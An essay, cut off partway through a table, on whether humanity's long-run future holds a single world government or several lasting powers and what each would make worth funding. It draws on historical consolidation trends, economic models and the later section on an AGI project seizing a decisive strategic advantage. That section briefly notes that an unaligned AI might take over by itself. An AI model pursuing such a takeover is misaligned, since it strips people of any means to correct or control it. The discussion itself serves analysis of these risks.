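# World government or many lasting powers: which long-run future to expect, and what each would make worth funding

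## What the two forecasts say

Some writers expect a single world government, or some other dominant power, to govern humanity over the coming centuries and millennia, and think later generations will find it hard to change. Others expect several independent powers to last, with no authority above them, and to have trouble acting together. The arguments come from political theory, economics, international relations and, more recently, research on advanced artificial intelligence.

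A foundation with a fixed budget wants to improve the long-run future. If it expects one government, it has reason to fund work on that government's constitution, including who gets a vote and how it could be amended. If it expects many powers, the same money might go to treaty verification or to ways for rivals to make binding promises. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason for the second priority. According to standard theories of international relations, nations struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they can't reliably commit to peaceful agreements. Before the foundation can choose, it needs to know what each forecast predicts, because the usual terms for the two futures can each describe very different worlds.

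### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

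"Agency" is used loosely here. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, a moral code that spreads because its followers favour one another, and even a collection of cultures that have come to share the same basic values. In an email of November 1998, while still looking for a good definition, he wrote that a singleton need not have one mind and could contain many independent human ones. He was thinking mainly of global efficiency. He thought the Darwinian race to colonise space described by the economist Robin Hanson was incompatible with a singleton because it would be so wasteful.

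Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have organised themselves at ever higher levels. But some of the outcomes he counts as singletons would look like pluralism, the lasting existence of several independent top-level powers. In these outcomes, there would be separate countries with separate laws and no world capital, and only a shared morality would constrain everyone's behaviour. Somebody who puts a 60% probability on a singleton may therefore put a much lower one on a world government.

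A world government is a singleton that is also a state. The sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined a state by its means: it is the community that, inside its own borders, makes good its claim to "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, drops the territorial limit, so that a world state covers all of human civilisation, including any settlements in space. (Bostrom agrees on this point: a government of Earth alone would not be a singleton if independent colonies lay within reach.)

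The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, also starts from Weber. In his version, a world state would not need a president, and national armies could survive provided that some common structure could command them against a threat. But people must regard the state's power as rightful, so Wendt would not count a worldwide empire that ruled by violence alone as a state, even though it would be a singleton.

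A hegemon, by contrast, is one country or allied bloc far stronger than all the others together, whether or not it governs them. Such strength does not guarantee control. Assadi points out that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of gross world product might have real leverage over a coalition with 95%. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence.

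Multilateral coordination means that independent powers make and keep agreements with no government above them, as they did when they limited the use of CFCs to protect the ozone layer. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is blurry here, because he writes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and a group of states that kept its agreements well enough could too. The two powers he gives a singleton draw a clearer line. There is a singleton if something can reliably stop the strongest member from quitting and rearming, but there are still several powers if the others can only protest, impose sanctions or fight a war they might lose.

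### Four cases near the border

The United Nations is a case of multilateral coordination because its Security Council cannot restrain the states that could threaten the Council's supremacy. Under the United Nations Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council may order military action. But the members supply the forces, under special agreements that each of them must ratify, and pay the expenses. Each of the five permanent members can also veto any decision that is not procedural. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for votes on the use of force, so a permanent member can block action against itself.

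Wendt thought that the European Union already came close to meeting his conditions regionally, and that a "completed" version, made global, would be a world state. The EU has an internal market and a currency, which give it a share of Bostrom's second power. But Wendt requires states to surrender sovereignty at least over security, and the EU treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The Union may act only within the competences that its members confer, and any member may decide to withdraw under Article 50. A global EU in its present form would therefore be a world of many powers with unusually deep coordination.

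The United States between 1781 and 1789 is harder to place, and Assadi leaves open whether it was one state or many. The Articles of Confederation, reproduced on the National Archives' page *Articles of Confederation (1777)*, gave Congress the sole right to decide on war and peace, except where a state faced invasion, and made it the last resort on appeal in disputes between states. But each state kept its sovereignty and its own militia, and because Congress could not tax, the state legislatures levied the taxes for the common treasury. Weber's formula therefore doesn't settle the case, since Congress held most of the right to make war while the states kept most of the means. Judged by what Congress could have done to a large state that refused to obey, the United States was probably several powers, though the case is close.

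Two rival states, the only great powers left, could sign a disarmament treaty and have machines enforce it. Whether this creates a singleton depends on who controls the machines. *Freeing Thucydides* (2026), an essay on the website LessWrong, describes rivals who hand control of their weapons to a common AI system. Neither side can trust the other's promise to disarm, since whoever disarms first is at the other's mercy, but both might trust an enforcer that follows fixed rules and punishes violations. The essay rightly classes the result as a singleton, because neither state could take its weapons back. Even with no say over anything except weapons, the enforcer has a large part of Bostrom's second power if it alone determines whether anyone can move a border by force. Bostrom also explicitly allows for a singleton that is a machine guarding only a few background conditions.

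*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a different design. Two states each keep their own AI agents, which follow their state's instructions unless an instruction would breach a designated treaty. No higher authority governs the states. As long as either state can replace its agents with unrestricted ones, this is multilateral coordination with better tools. If neither could, the treaty would start to resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, and the two states would have formed a singleton without a central enforcer.

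### How many powers, and how changeable

How many powers are at the top is a separate question from how easily the order can change. The Articles of Confederation called the American union "perpetual" and required every state legislature to consent to any amendment, yet the present Constitution replaced them after eight years. People often conflate the two questions. Ben Hoffman writes in *Paths to singleton* that a singleton, once achieved, is "overwhelmingly likely to be a stable outcome". The LessWrong wiki's *Singleton* entry also describes a singleton as strongly stable, without conditions.

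A singleton could end, even though an agency that can defeat every threat sounds permanent. The definition describes only what the agency can do at a given time, and it might lose that ability later. It might also choose to change. A world republic, for example, could vote to adopt a new constitution or to break up. Bostrom, more careful than some of his readers, says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and he ties this to surveillance, mind control and other security technologies good enough to prevent any challenge from within.

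The future could have one power or many, and either arrangement could be fixed or open to change, which makes four kinds of future. A world dictatorship with that sort of surveillance would be a fixed future with one power.

A single world power could also be changeable. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people can. They think such a project might get so far ahead that it becomes a de facto world government. In that case, they would want its governing agreement to be openly temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years. Their precedent is the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. According to *How to make the future better*, talks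 on definitive agreements opened after five years and succeeded four years later. But Intelsat did not have an army, and it is an open question whether a body that could ignore its own expiry date would respect it.

Today's world has many powers in a changeable order, in which borders and alliances shift and states rise and decline. The remaining combination, many powers in a fixed order, gets less attention. It might come about through defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory is much easier than taking it. Assadi notes that local authorities could then ignore competitive pressure and make their own choices. If defence dominance lasted, the division of territory in place when it began might last too. For a funder, this outcome is more like a permanent dictatorship than like the present, because early decisions last in both.

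### What "default" means, and by when

People who argue for one forecast often call it the default, meaning the outcome to expect if nobody makes a special effort to bring it about or prevent it. Campaigns for or against world federation count as special effort, but ordinary ambition does not, since governments will seek advantage and diplomats will sign treaties whatever a foundation does. The line is not sharp, because someone trying to conquer the world is also making a special effort. It is sensible to treat the default as already including whatever conquerors are likely to try.

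A forecast of the default outcome also needs a date. Wendt guessed in 2003 that a world state would emerge within 100 years, though his argument doesn't depend on that guess. Bostrom says "eventually". Assadi observes that a world government could last a million years, dissolve into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life. These three claims are compatible, because the same person could expect many powers in 50 years, one in 1,000 years and many again in a million years.

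The probability that a world government exists depends heavily on how far ahead we forecast. As a made-up example, suppose that in any century without a world government, one forms with probability *p* = 5%, and that in any century with one, it dissolves with probability *q*. If there is none at the start, the probability that one exists after *t* centuries is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*t*).

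| Chance of dissolving, per century | After 50 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 40% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 38% | 83% |
| 20% | 3% | 19% | 20% |

At 50 years, the rate of dissolution makes almost no difference. At a million years, the starting point no longer matters, only the balance between *p* and *q*. If a world government can never dissolve, even a small chance of forming one makes it nearly certain by then. A constant chance per century is unrealistic, especially if advanced AI concentrates most of the opportunity in a few decades. Still, a forecast for 2076 depends mostly on whether world governments form, while a forecast for the very long run depends at least as much on whether they last.

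### Shape it, resist it or insure against it

A foundation that has settled on a default forecast and a date still has to decide what to fund. MacAskill and Hadshar want to shape the outcome. They argue that the chance of an AGI project coming to govern the world strengthens the case for having it led by governments instead of a company, and by a coalition of democracies instead of one country. They add that this is not an all-things-considered recommendation. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* instead argues for resisting a similar prospect, by ensuring that a takeover by a single AGI never becomes plausible.

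The foundation could also insure against the default turning out badly, by limiting the loss without trying to change the odds. Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that if it goes wrong, a whole civilisation goes wrong with it. In a world of many states, people can leave a failing country, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. He suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside itself for this reason. Funding legal work on regional autonomy under a world government would be one form of insurance.

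The forecast alone is not enough to choose among these. Let *p* now stand for the probability of ending up with one power. If the foundation's money would make that future better by *a*, then shaping is worth *p* × *a*. If the money would instead lower *p* by *d*, and a future of many powers would be better by *g*, then resisting is worth *d* × *g*. A confident forecast of one power raises *p* but doesn't change *a* or *g*, and *g* may well be negative. The forecast may be evidence that *d* is small, if strong tendencies are hard to stop, but a likely outcome can still depend on a few decisions that somebody could influence.

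Any of these efforts can also backfire. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous, and that in some situations trying to prevent one could be too. Assadi worries that attempts to prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, may fail or increase other risks. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that countries outside the leading AGI project would be more likely to steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes if they saw a world government coming. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore offer those countries major benefits from AGI, along with credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

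## Does history point towards a world government?

Political units have been getting larger and fewer for thousands of years, and this is the main historical reason to expect a single world power. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. More recently they have added multinational organisations, regional alliances and other international bodies. Bostrom thinks that extending this trend leads to a singleton, and he gives this as a reason for thinking one more likely than not.

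### The trend and what drove it

The argument that history points towards a world government has three premises: the highest level of political organisation has been rising, it will keep rising, and it won't stop while several independent powers are left.

History supports a trend towards higher levels of political organization as far as the nation state. The later entries on Bostrom's list are international bodies, which are evidence that states cooperate more than they used to but aren't a new level of authority above the state. A city that Rome absorbed could no longer go to war on its own account, but France belongs to the United Nations, the European Union and NATO and still decides for itself when to use its nuclear weapons.

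Assadi finds a similar trend in biology, where single cells came first, then sponges, then animals with specialised organs, and then ant colonies and wolf packs. But he also observes that no organism has ever included all of life, and no state has ever ruled the whole world. The lack of a past world state is only modest evidence against a future one, because for most of history nobody could have run one. Before the telegraph, an order could take months to cross the world, so the relevant record is less than two centuries long.

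Whether the rise will continue depends on what caused it. In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that the cause was war between people who had nowhere to flee. He had worked among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in a self-governing village of about 145 people. Their farming produced more per unit of land than that of the Inca, whose empire held some ten million, so a food surplus alone could not explain why states formed. He thought the surrounding land made the difference. A defeated village in the Amazon could move through the forest and start again, but the fertile valleys of coastal Peru had desert on both sides, mountains at one end and the sea at the other. Losers there had to stay and submit, and over time villages became chiefdoms and then kingdoms. Carneiro found the same enclosed geography along the Nile and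 in the Valley of Mexico.

On this theory, the whole Earth now resembles a Peruvian valley, since states have claimed nearly all the land. But the theory also assumes that conquerors gain from conquest, and nuclear weapons have made attacking the strongest states ruinous. Carneiro called the trend towards a world state irresistible, yet he told an interviewer that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he was right about that, and nobody can conquer a nuclear power, the process he described could stall with several powers left.

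### Putting a date on it

Carneiro estimated that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, most of them villages, and had fallen to 193 by the time he spoke. If the number kept falling by the same average percentage each year, it would reach one around the year 4350. Carneiro expected a world state to take hundreds of years, maybe thousands, to form.

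A simple count treats Monaco and Russia as equals. The political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, used an "effective number" of states instead, which gives large states more weight. If *s*ᵢ is each state's share of the world's land or people, the effective number is

*N* = 1 / Σ*s*ᵢ²

Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the total have an effective number of 3.0, about as concentrated as three equal states. Small states barely affect the measure, which helps because historians know least about them. Taagepera took states' areas from maps in historical atlases and combined them with estimates of past populations. He treated all the world's dry land except Antarctica as one system for the whole 5,000 years, although the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for most of that time.

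By area, the effective number fell from perhaps a million 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. He fitted a constant percentage decline to each series, with *t* as the calendar year:

*N*(area) = 1300 e^(−0.0019*t*)

*N*(population) = 31 e^(−0.0008*t*)

The area curve explains 90% of the variation in the logarithm of the number, and the population curve explains 68%. The area curve reaches one, meaning a world state, around 3800, and the population curve does so around 4300. The past values by area lie within a factor of ten of the fitted line, and the lower edge of that band reaches one around 2600. Taagepera therefore thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear, even briefly, in the next six centuries.

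Taagepera compared his dates with three earlier projections. Naroll (1967) estimated an even chance of a world state by 2200. Marano (1973) extrapolated the growth of the largest empire until it covered all the Earth's land, and Carneiro (1978) projected the number of political units. Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok updated Taagepera's work in 2024. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* repeats the calculation with effective numbers, and a companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extrapolates the largest state's share of land and people.

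| Projection | What it extends | One state around |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of historical empires | 2200 (even chance) |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number, by area | 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number, by population | 4300 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, by area | 3700 |
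| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, by population | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of land | 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Most populous state's share of people | 5300 |

The estimates differ by 3,000 years, but their main problem is that they assume consolidation will continue until one power is left. Any quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year eventually falls to one, so fitting such a curve can't show whether consolidation will stop at five powers or at two. Taagepera said all such extrapolations would remain highly speculative until somebody could explain the mechanism behind them quantitatively.

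The two series also differ over the last 1,900 years. The effective number by population had fallen to about 5 by AD 100, when Han China and Rome were at their height. It returned to that level after 1800 and rose to 15 in 1995. Taagepera described the period since AD 100 as essentially stationary. Much of the later consolidation by area involved nearly empty land. The Mongols took steppe, and the British Empire included the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. Almost no unclaimed land is left, so any new record-holder will have to take territory from another state or merge with one.

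Communications present a similar difficulty. Taagepera and Nemčok link the main jumps in the size of the largest empires to faster messages. For example, the kings of the Persian Empire, founded around 550 BC, used relay stations to keep control of distant governors. But a message can now cross the world in under a second, so this source of growth is nearly exhausted. Other technologies might replace it. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and reliable lie detection could make a singleton easier to form, though he also thinks cryptography could make a strongly centralised one harder.

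Large states have not become more durable either. Taagepera found that the median large polity spent 130 years at more than half its peak size, and that this figure had not changed in 5,000 years. A world state that lasted no longer than a typical empire would take up only a short period of history.

### More states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now. Taagepera's measure by area fell to its lowest value, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. It had risen to 19 by 1990, and the break-up of the Soviet Union raised it to 24.

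*Global State Formation*, a paper on the growth of states since the Bronze Age, treats decolonisation as partly masking the long trend towards larger units. Taagepera likewise saw only a small upward kink in his curve. He also saw little room for further fragmentation. Even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India, the effective number would stay below 30.

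The rise from 9 to 24 matters a good deal for the next few centuries, even though it looks small on a graph that begins at a million. It came from the break-up of empires between 1925 and 1995, and at the long-run rate of decline, getting back to 9 would take about 500 years. Naroll's early date partly reflects an assumption that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. Taagepera noted that someone could have said the same of the British Empire seventy years before.

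Wendt takes the new states as evidence for his forecast. In 1945 most of the world's people lived in empires that did not treat them as full subjects. They fought for states of their own, and he thinks that peoples who have won this recognition can later consent to join something larger. He may be right, but he is then counting both a fall and a rise in the number of states as evidence for his theory. A better test of the theory would be whether the new states go on to give up control of their armed forces. So far, even the members of the European Union have kept that control.

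### Whether a balance of power would stop the last merger

Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, thinks that anyone who rejects the forecast has to claim that consolidation will stop before it produces a world state, perhaps with two states that balance each other forever, and he finds this implausible. But balance-of-power theory offers a reason to expect consolidation to stop early, since it predicts that when one state threatens to dominate, the others will arm themselves or form an alliance against it.

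*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues, 2007) checked balance-of-power theory against eight case studies and found no general tendency towards balance. The cases together cover more than 2,000 years, and most are far from modern Europe. *The balance of power in world history* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth) collected longer case studies, including one of Assyria, which came to dominate the ancient Near East. In China, the state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals by 221 BC. Threatened states often left the fighting to one another or sided with the rising power. The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* and concluded that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory but might be compatible with a weak one.

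Whether conquerors could keep what they won depended heavily on how they administered it. Carneiro's chiefdoms are a small-scale example. The paramount chief of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, left defeated chiefs in office, and by 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, replaced defeated chiefs with his own brothers and sons, and his chiefdom held together better.

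These cases mean that nobody should count on a balance of power to keep the world divided. They are weaker evidence that the world will unite. Each of the winners dominated a region and still had outsiders to deal with, as Rome had the Parthians, and none of them faced an opponent that could destroy its cities after losing the war. (A large enough lead in AI might remove that obstacle, which is a separate route to a world government.)

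### How many states would be efficient

Conquest explains much of the past, but countries might also merge because it pays. Robin Hanson, an economist who writes often on the long-term future, lists the main gains and costs in *Will World Government Rot?*. A larger government can set common standards, open trade over a wider area, provide global public goods and suppress wars between its parts. It must also govern people who want different things, which makes agreement harder and rebellion more likely. (His own additional worry is that a global system might decay.)

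Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore (1997) modelled this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations*. In their model, the world's population, normalised to one, is spread evenly along a line of length one. A person's position on the line represents both where they live and what kind of government they want. Each country has one government, at its midpoint, which costs *k* to run whatever the country's size. A government is worth *g* to someone at the same point, and its value falls by *ga* for each unit of distance.

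Suppose there are *N* countries of equal size. Each has length 1/*N*, so people live at an average distance of 1/(4*N*) from their government. The average loss from distance is *ga*/(4*N*), and the governments together cost *kN*. The efficient number of countries makes the sum of the two as small as possible:

cost(*N*) = *ga*/(4*N*) + *kN*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *ga*/(4*N*²) = *k*, and so

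*N** = ½√(*ga*/*k*)

If *ga*/*k* = 100, the efficient number is 5. The total cost is then 10*k*, compared with 10.25*k* for four countries and 26*k* for one. One country costs less than two only if *ga*/4 + *k* is less than *ga*/8 + 2*k*, that is, if *ga* is below 8*k*. One world state is therefore efficient only if people's preferences are fairly similar or separate governments are very expensive.

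People may not choose the efficient number of countries. When majorities in the affected countries decide whether to create a new one, the number in the model settles at about √(*ga*/(2*k*)), or 7 in the example. People far from the capital have a reason to leave because they pay the same tax as everyone else but get less for it. Alesina and Spolaore concluded that democratisation leads to secessions. They also found that more countries form as the world economy becomes more integrated, because a small country that can trade freely doesn't need a large home market. Both results fit the rise in the number of states since 1945 and count against the common idea that trade and democracy must lead towards political union.

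The model leaves out wars and arms races. A simple way to add them is to suppose every state beyond the first imposes an expected loss *c* on the world. The efficient number of states then becomes ½√(*ga*/(*k* + *c*)), and in the example one state is best once *c* is more than 11.5 times *k*. Unification could therefore be efficient in a sufficiently dangerous world, even if people disagreed a great deal. But most of the danger from one more state falls on people outside it, who don't get a vote on whether it secedes.

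### Wendt's five stages

Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* is the most ambitious attempt to show that states will nevertheless unite. He thinks two forces drive them towards this. First, people want others to recognise them as full persons, both individually and as members of groups, and will fight if they don't get this recognition. Second, rivalry between states produces ever more destructive weapons, which makes fighting harder to bear.

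He describes five stages, though the world may skip some or fall back for a time. In the first, states see each other as enemies with no rights. Either one conquers another, or they exhaust themselves and agree to recognise each other, as European states did in the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Recognition leads to a society of states, which respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As these wars become more destructive, people grow less willing to die in them, and governments learn to settle disputes peacefully. The result is a world society, in which individuals as well as states have some standing. It has no defence against a state that turns aggressive, so its members promise to defend one another.

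Kant's forecast stopped at this fourth stage, collective security. Wendt thinks it can't last, because a member could still leave and rearm. More importantly for him, each state keeps the right to decide that foreigners are enemies and may be killed. Recognition that depends on somebody's goodwill isn't secure, so people will press for an authority that can enforce it. That authority would be a world state, the fifth stage.

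A conquering empire could appear along the way, but Wendt thinks it would eventually either break up or grant its subjects equal standing. He argues that the Axis powers would have faced the same choice if they had won the Second World War.

The last step of Wendt's argument is the weakest. He argues that states which already defend each other have no reason to keep their obligations non-binding unless they want to be able to change their minds, but a cautious government wants that option. He accepts that great powers are the main obstacle, and replies that small states will acquire more destructive weapons and make it too dangerous to refuse them. His example in 2003 was North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States has mostly responded with sanctions and deterrence, and has not offered to share sovereignty. If nuclear weapons make war between great powers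 suicidal, as Wendt says, they might also let those powers remain separate indefinitely.

Shannon and Wendt (2005) disagreed in the *European Journal of International Relations* about how much choice Wendt's theory allows. Vaughn Shannon objected that Wendt's earlier work had stressed that people can choose who they want to be, and so what interests they pursue. If they can, some may keep choosing to be citizens of a separate nation. Wendt answered that choices determine the path, but the structure of the system determines where it leads. This answer assumes that the structure determines the outcome, which is what he needed to establish. He also allows for setbacks of any length, so it is hard to think of an observation that would count against the theory.

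His timing is doubtful too. In the 2015 talk, Wendt said the process would take 100 or 200 years, and his first piece of evidence was the fall from about 600,000 political units to fewer than 200. Taagepera's fits to the same decline put a world state more than 1,500 years away. A LessWrong post about the risks and benefits of a single world government argues more broadly that theories of this type identify an equilibrium but not how long it takes to reach, and that technology may change political conditions completely before then.

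By 2015 Wendt thought his explanation also needed a moral argument. Liberal democrats believe that power should answer to the people it affects, yet a sovereign state may kill foreigners who have no say in its decisions. He thinks Americans will eventually find this hypocrisy intolerable and join a world state, although he concedes nobody can force them to. The argument also depends on liberal democracy first spreading everywhere. If it is right, it explains why a world state would be more just. Predicting one also requires evidence that powerful countries give up control of their armies when they notice an inconsistency in their values, and there is very little such evidence in the historical record.

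### When the world needs governing

Other writers start from the dangers of a divided world. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a collective action problem in which countries are reluctant to deal with dangers that no state causes or can fix alone. It then treats the possibility of a world government as a separate question.

Bostrom (2019) developed the most extreme version of the concern in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the world has limited means of stopping individuals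 or small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, it has limited means of solving global coordination problems, and at least a few people are willing to cause mass destruction. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade, so a vulnerable world does not necessarily end in extinction.

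One of Bostrom's examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from common materials. Preventing its use would require very intrusive policing in every country, and one country that refused could leave everyone exposed. In another example, technology lets states safely destroy their rivals in a first strike. The remedy there would be some authority over the states themselves, because policing individuals would not help.

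Critics reply that better defences, such as vaccines and protective equipment, could arrive along with the dangerous technology. This helps in some cases, but a defence may have to reach billions of people before it works, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Another objection is that a government that can watch everyone may use this power to stay in office and neglect the pandemic it was meant to prevent. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that wars between countries might become conflicts between groups inside one country. Bostrom argues only that the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the stronger the reason for surveillance and global governance. He discusses such drawbacks and doesn't claim that either is desirable all things considered.

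Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't follow that a world government will form, because civilisations can fail to do what their survival requires. But the hypothesis does affect the forecast indirectly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 30% chance of effective global governance, and that civilisation has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 30% chance without it. Among the futures in which civilisation survives, the share with global governance is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.21), or about 56%. Someone planning for the very long run should perhaps use the higher number, since there will be nobody to govern in the futures where civilisation doesn't survive. But effective governance could also take the form of treaties that states reliably keep, so a world state would account for only part of the 56%.

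A disaster might also persuade people to unite. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars. This is the best historical evidence that danger produces political change, but the change was limited. Even after wars that killed tens of millions of people, the victors gave the League no army and gave the strongest members of the United Nations a veto.

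### Merging elites and weak institutions

Hanson observes that policies in different countries have become alike in areas such as medicine, finance, aviation, nuclear power and the response to pandemics. He thinks this is probably because policymakers increasingly belong to one international community and don't want to stray far from its consensus. Assadi gives the example of human cloning, on which very different countries have similar rules. He reports Hanson's view that national elites might in time merge into a single global elite and become a kind of world government. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on a disaster or on any plan to unite.

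Unlike the vulnerable world hypothesis, this describes a process already under way, so it is some evidence about what will happen. But the process is imitation, and officials who copy each other's rules can stop when their countries' interests conflict, because nobody will force them to continue. In 2021, governments that had adopted similar measures against Covid-19 still competed for vaccines, and India and the European Union restricted exports. If elites came to share values so completely that such conflicts disappeared, the result might be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, but it would not be a world state unless they also shared control of their armies.

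Existing international institutions don't have that control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can help a country with civilian nuclear power and withhold that help if the country seems to be building a weapon. Assadi thinks global bodies would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly. Assadi also thinks a world government could come from a source nobody expects. In AD 600, a person asking who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

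Wendt's 2015 evidence included the European Union's integration and the great powers' growing habit of seeking United Nations approval before using force, as they did in the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya. He acknowledged Kosovo and Iraq as exceptions. The record for 2025 and 2026 gives his forecast little support. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the World Health Organization, and a year later it did. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered withdrawal from dozens of other international bodies. Cooperation continued without Washington in some areas. The WHO's other members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, and a treaty to protect life in the high seas came into force in January 2026. Two years are a very short part of a trend that spans millennia, but none of the institutions the United States left had any means to stop their strongest member from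 leaving.

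## Could advanced AI put one country or coalition in charge?

A large enough lead in AI could produce a world government without centuries of consolidation or anyone's consent. Whoever builds AGI first might gain technology so powerful that alliances, treaties and even nuclear weapons no longer restrain them. A country might also become dominant peacefully, by growing until every other economy is tiny compared with its own.

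### From AGI project to world government

In their note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar begin by assuming that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can choose an AI system's goals and make it pursue them reliably. If it isn't, an AI system might take over by itself. That would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but no company or country would be running it.

The project then has to decide what to align its AGI to. It might write a constitution describing how the system should behave, but somebody has to interpret unclear passages and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the board has the last word, it controls the AGI and any later systems the AGI builds.

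An intelligence explosion comes next, in which AI systems doing AI research drive very fast AI progress. If it goes far enough, the project soon has superintelligence and nobody else does. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project might then automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

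At that point the project decides what happens to everyone else. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to, so MacAskill and Hadshar call it a de facto world government. It would become a state in Weber's sense only once people accepted its right to decide who may use force.

The argument relies mainly on an intelligence explosion. The project's power depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how far the project can proceed without outside help. MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they say only that current evidence can't rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. They also assume that other actors don't step in quickly enough.

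The assumption about the board matters less to the forecast. If a chief executive ignored the board, or several governments each held a veto over the AGI, that would change who rules and how well, but one agency would still be at the top.

### Why a state is a likelier holder than a company

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely to govern the world than a government or a group of governments. A company operates under a state with far more physical force. That state can monitor the company and take it over, or threaten to, once it sees how powerful the company is becoming.

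A government-led project has no such authority above it, but its rivals could threaten war or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips unless it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). A consortium of governments would be harder to pressure because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential enemies outside it.

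Private companies are building today's leading models, so a government would probably have to take over an existing project. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this if a company reaches AGI first. They worry that the resulting government-led project would be set up hastily and without other countries.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain the same advantage through economic growth, which would not require attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and he treats his conclusions as tentative.

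Economies have recently grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, which keeps their relative sizes constant. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 2%, it stays eight times the size. AGI might change this because a country could use its output to make more workers. It would build computers and robots, their work would add to output, and the extra output would pay for more computers and robots. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.)

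He illustrates this with a hyperbolic growth curve:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years, and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The curve follows from d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², which makes the growth rate *kY*, so an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. Output becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀), which is impossible in a real economy, so the formula applies only before physical limits slow growth.

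Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* = 0.01. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
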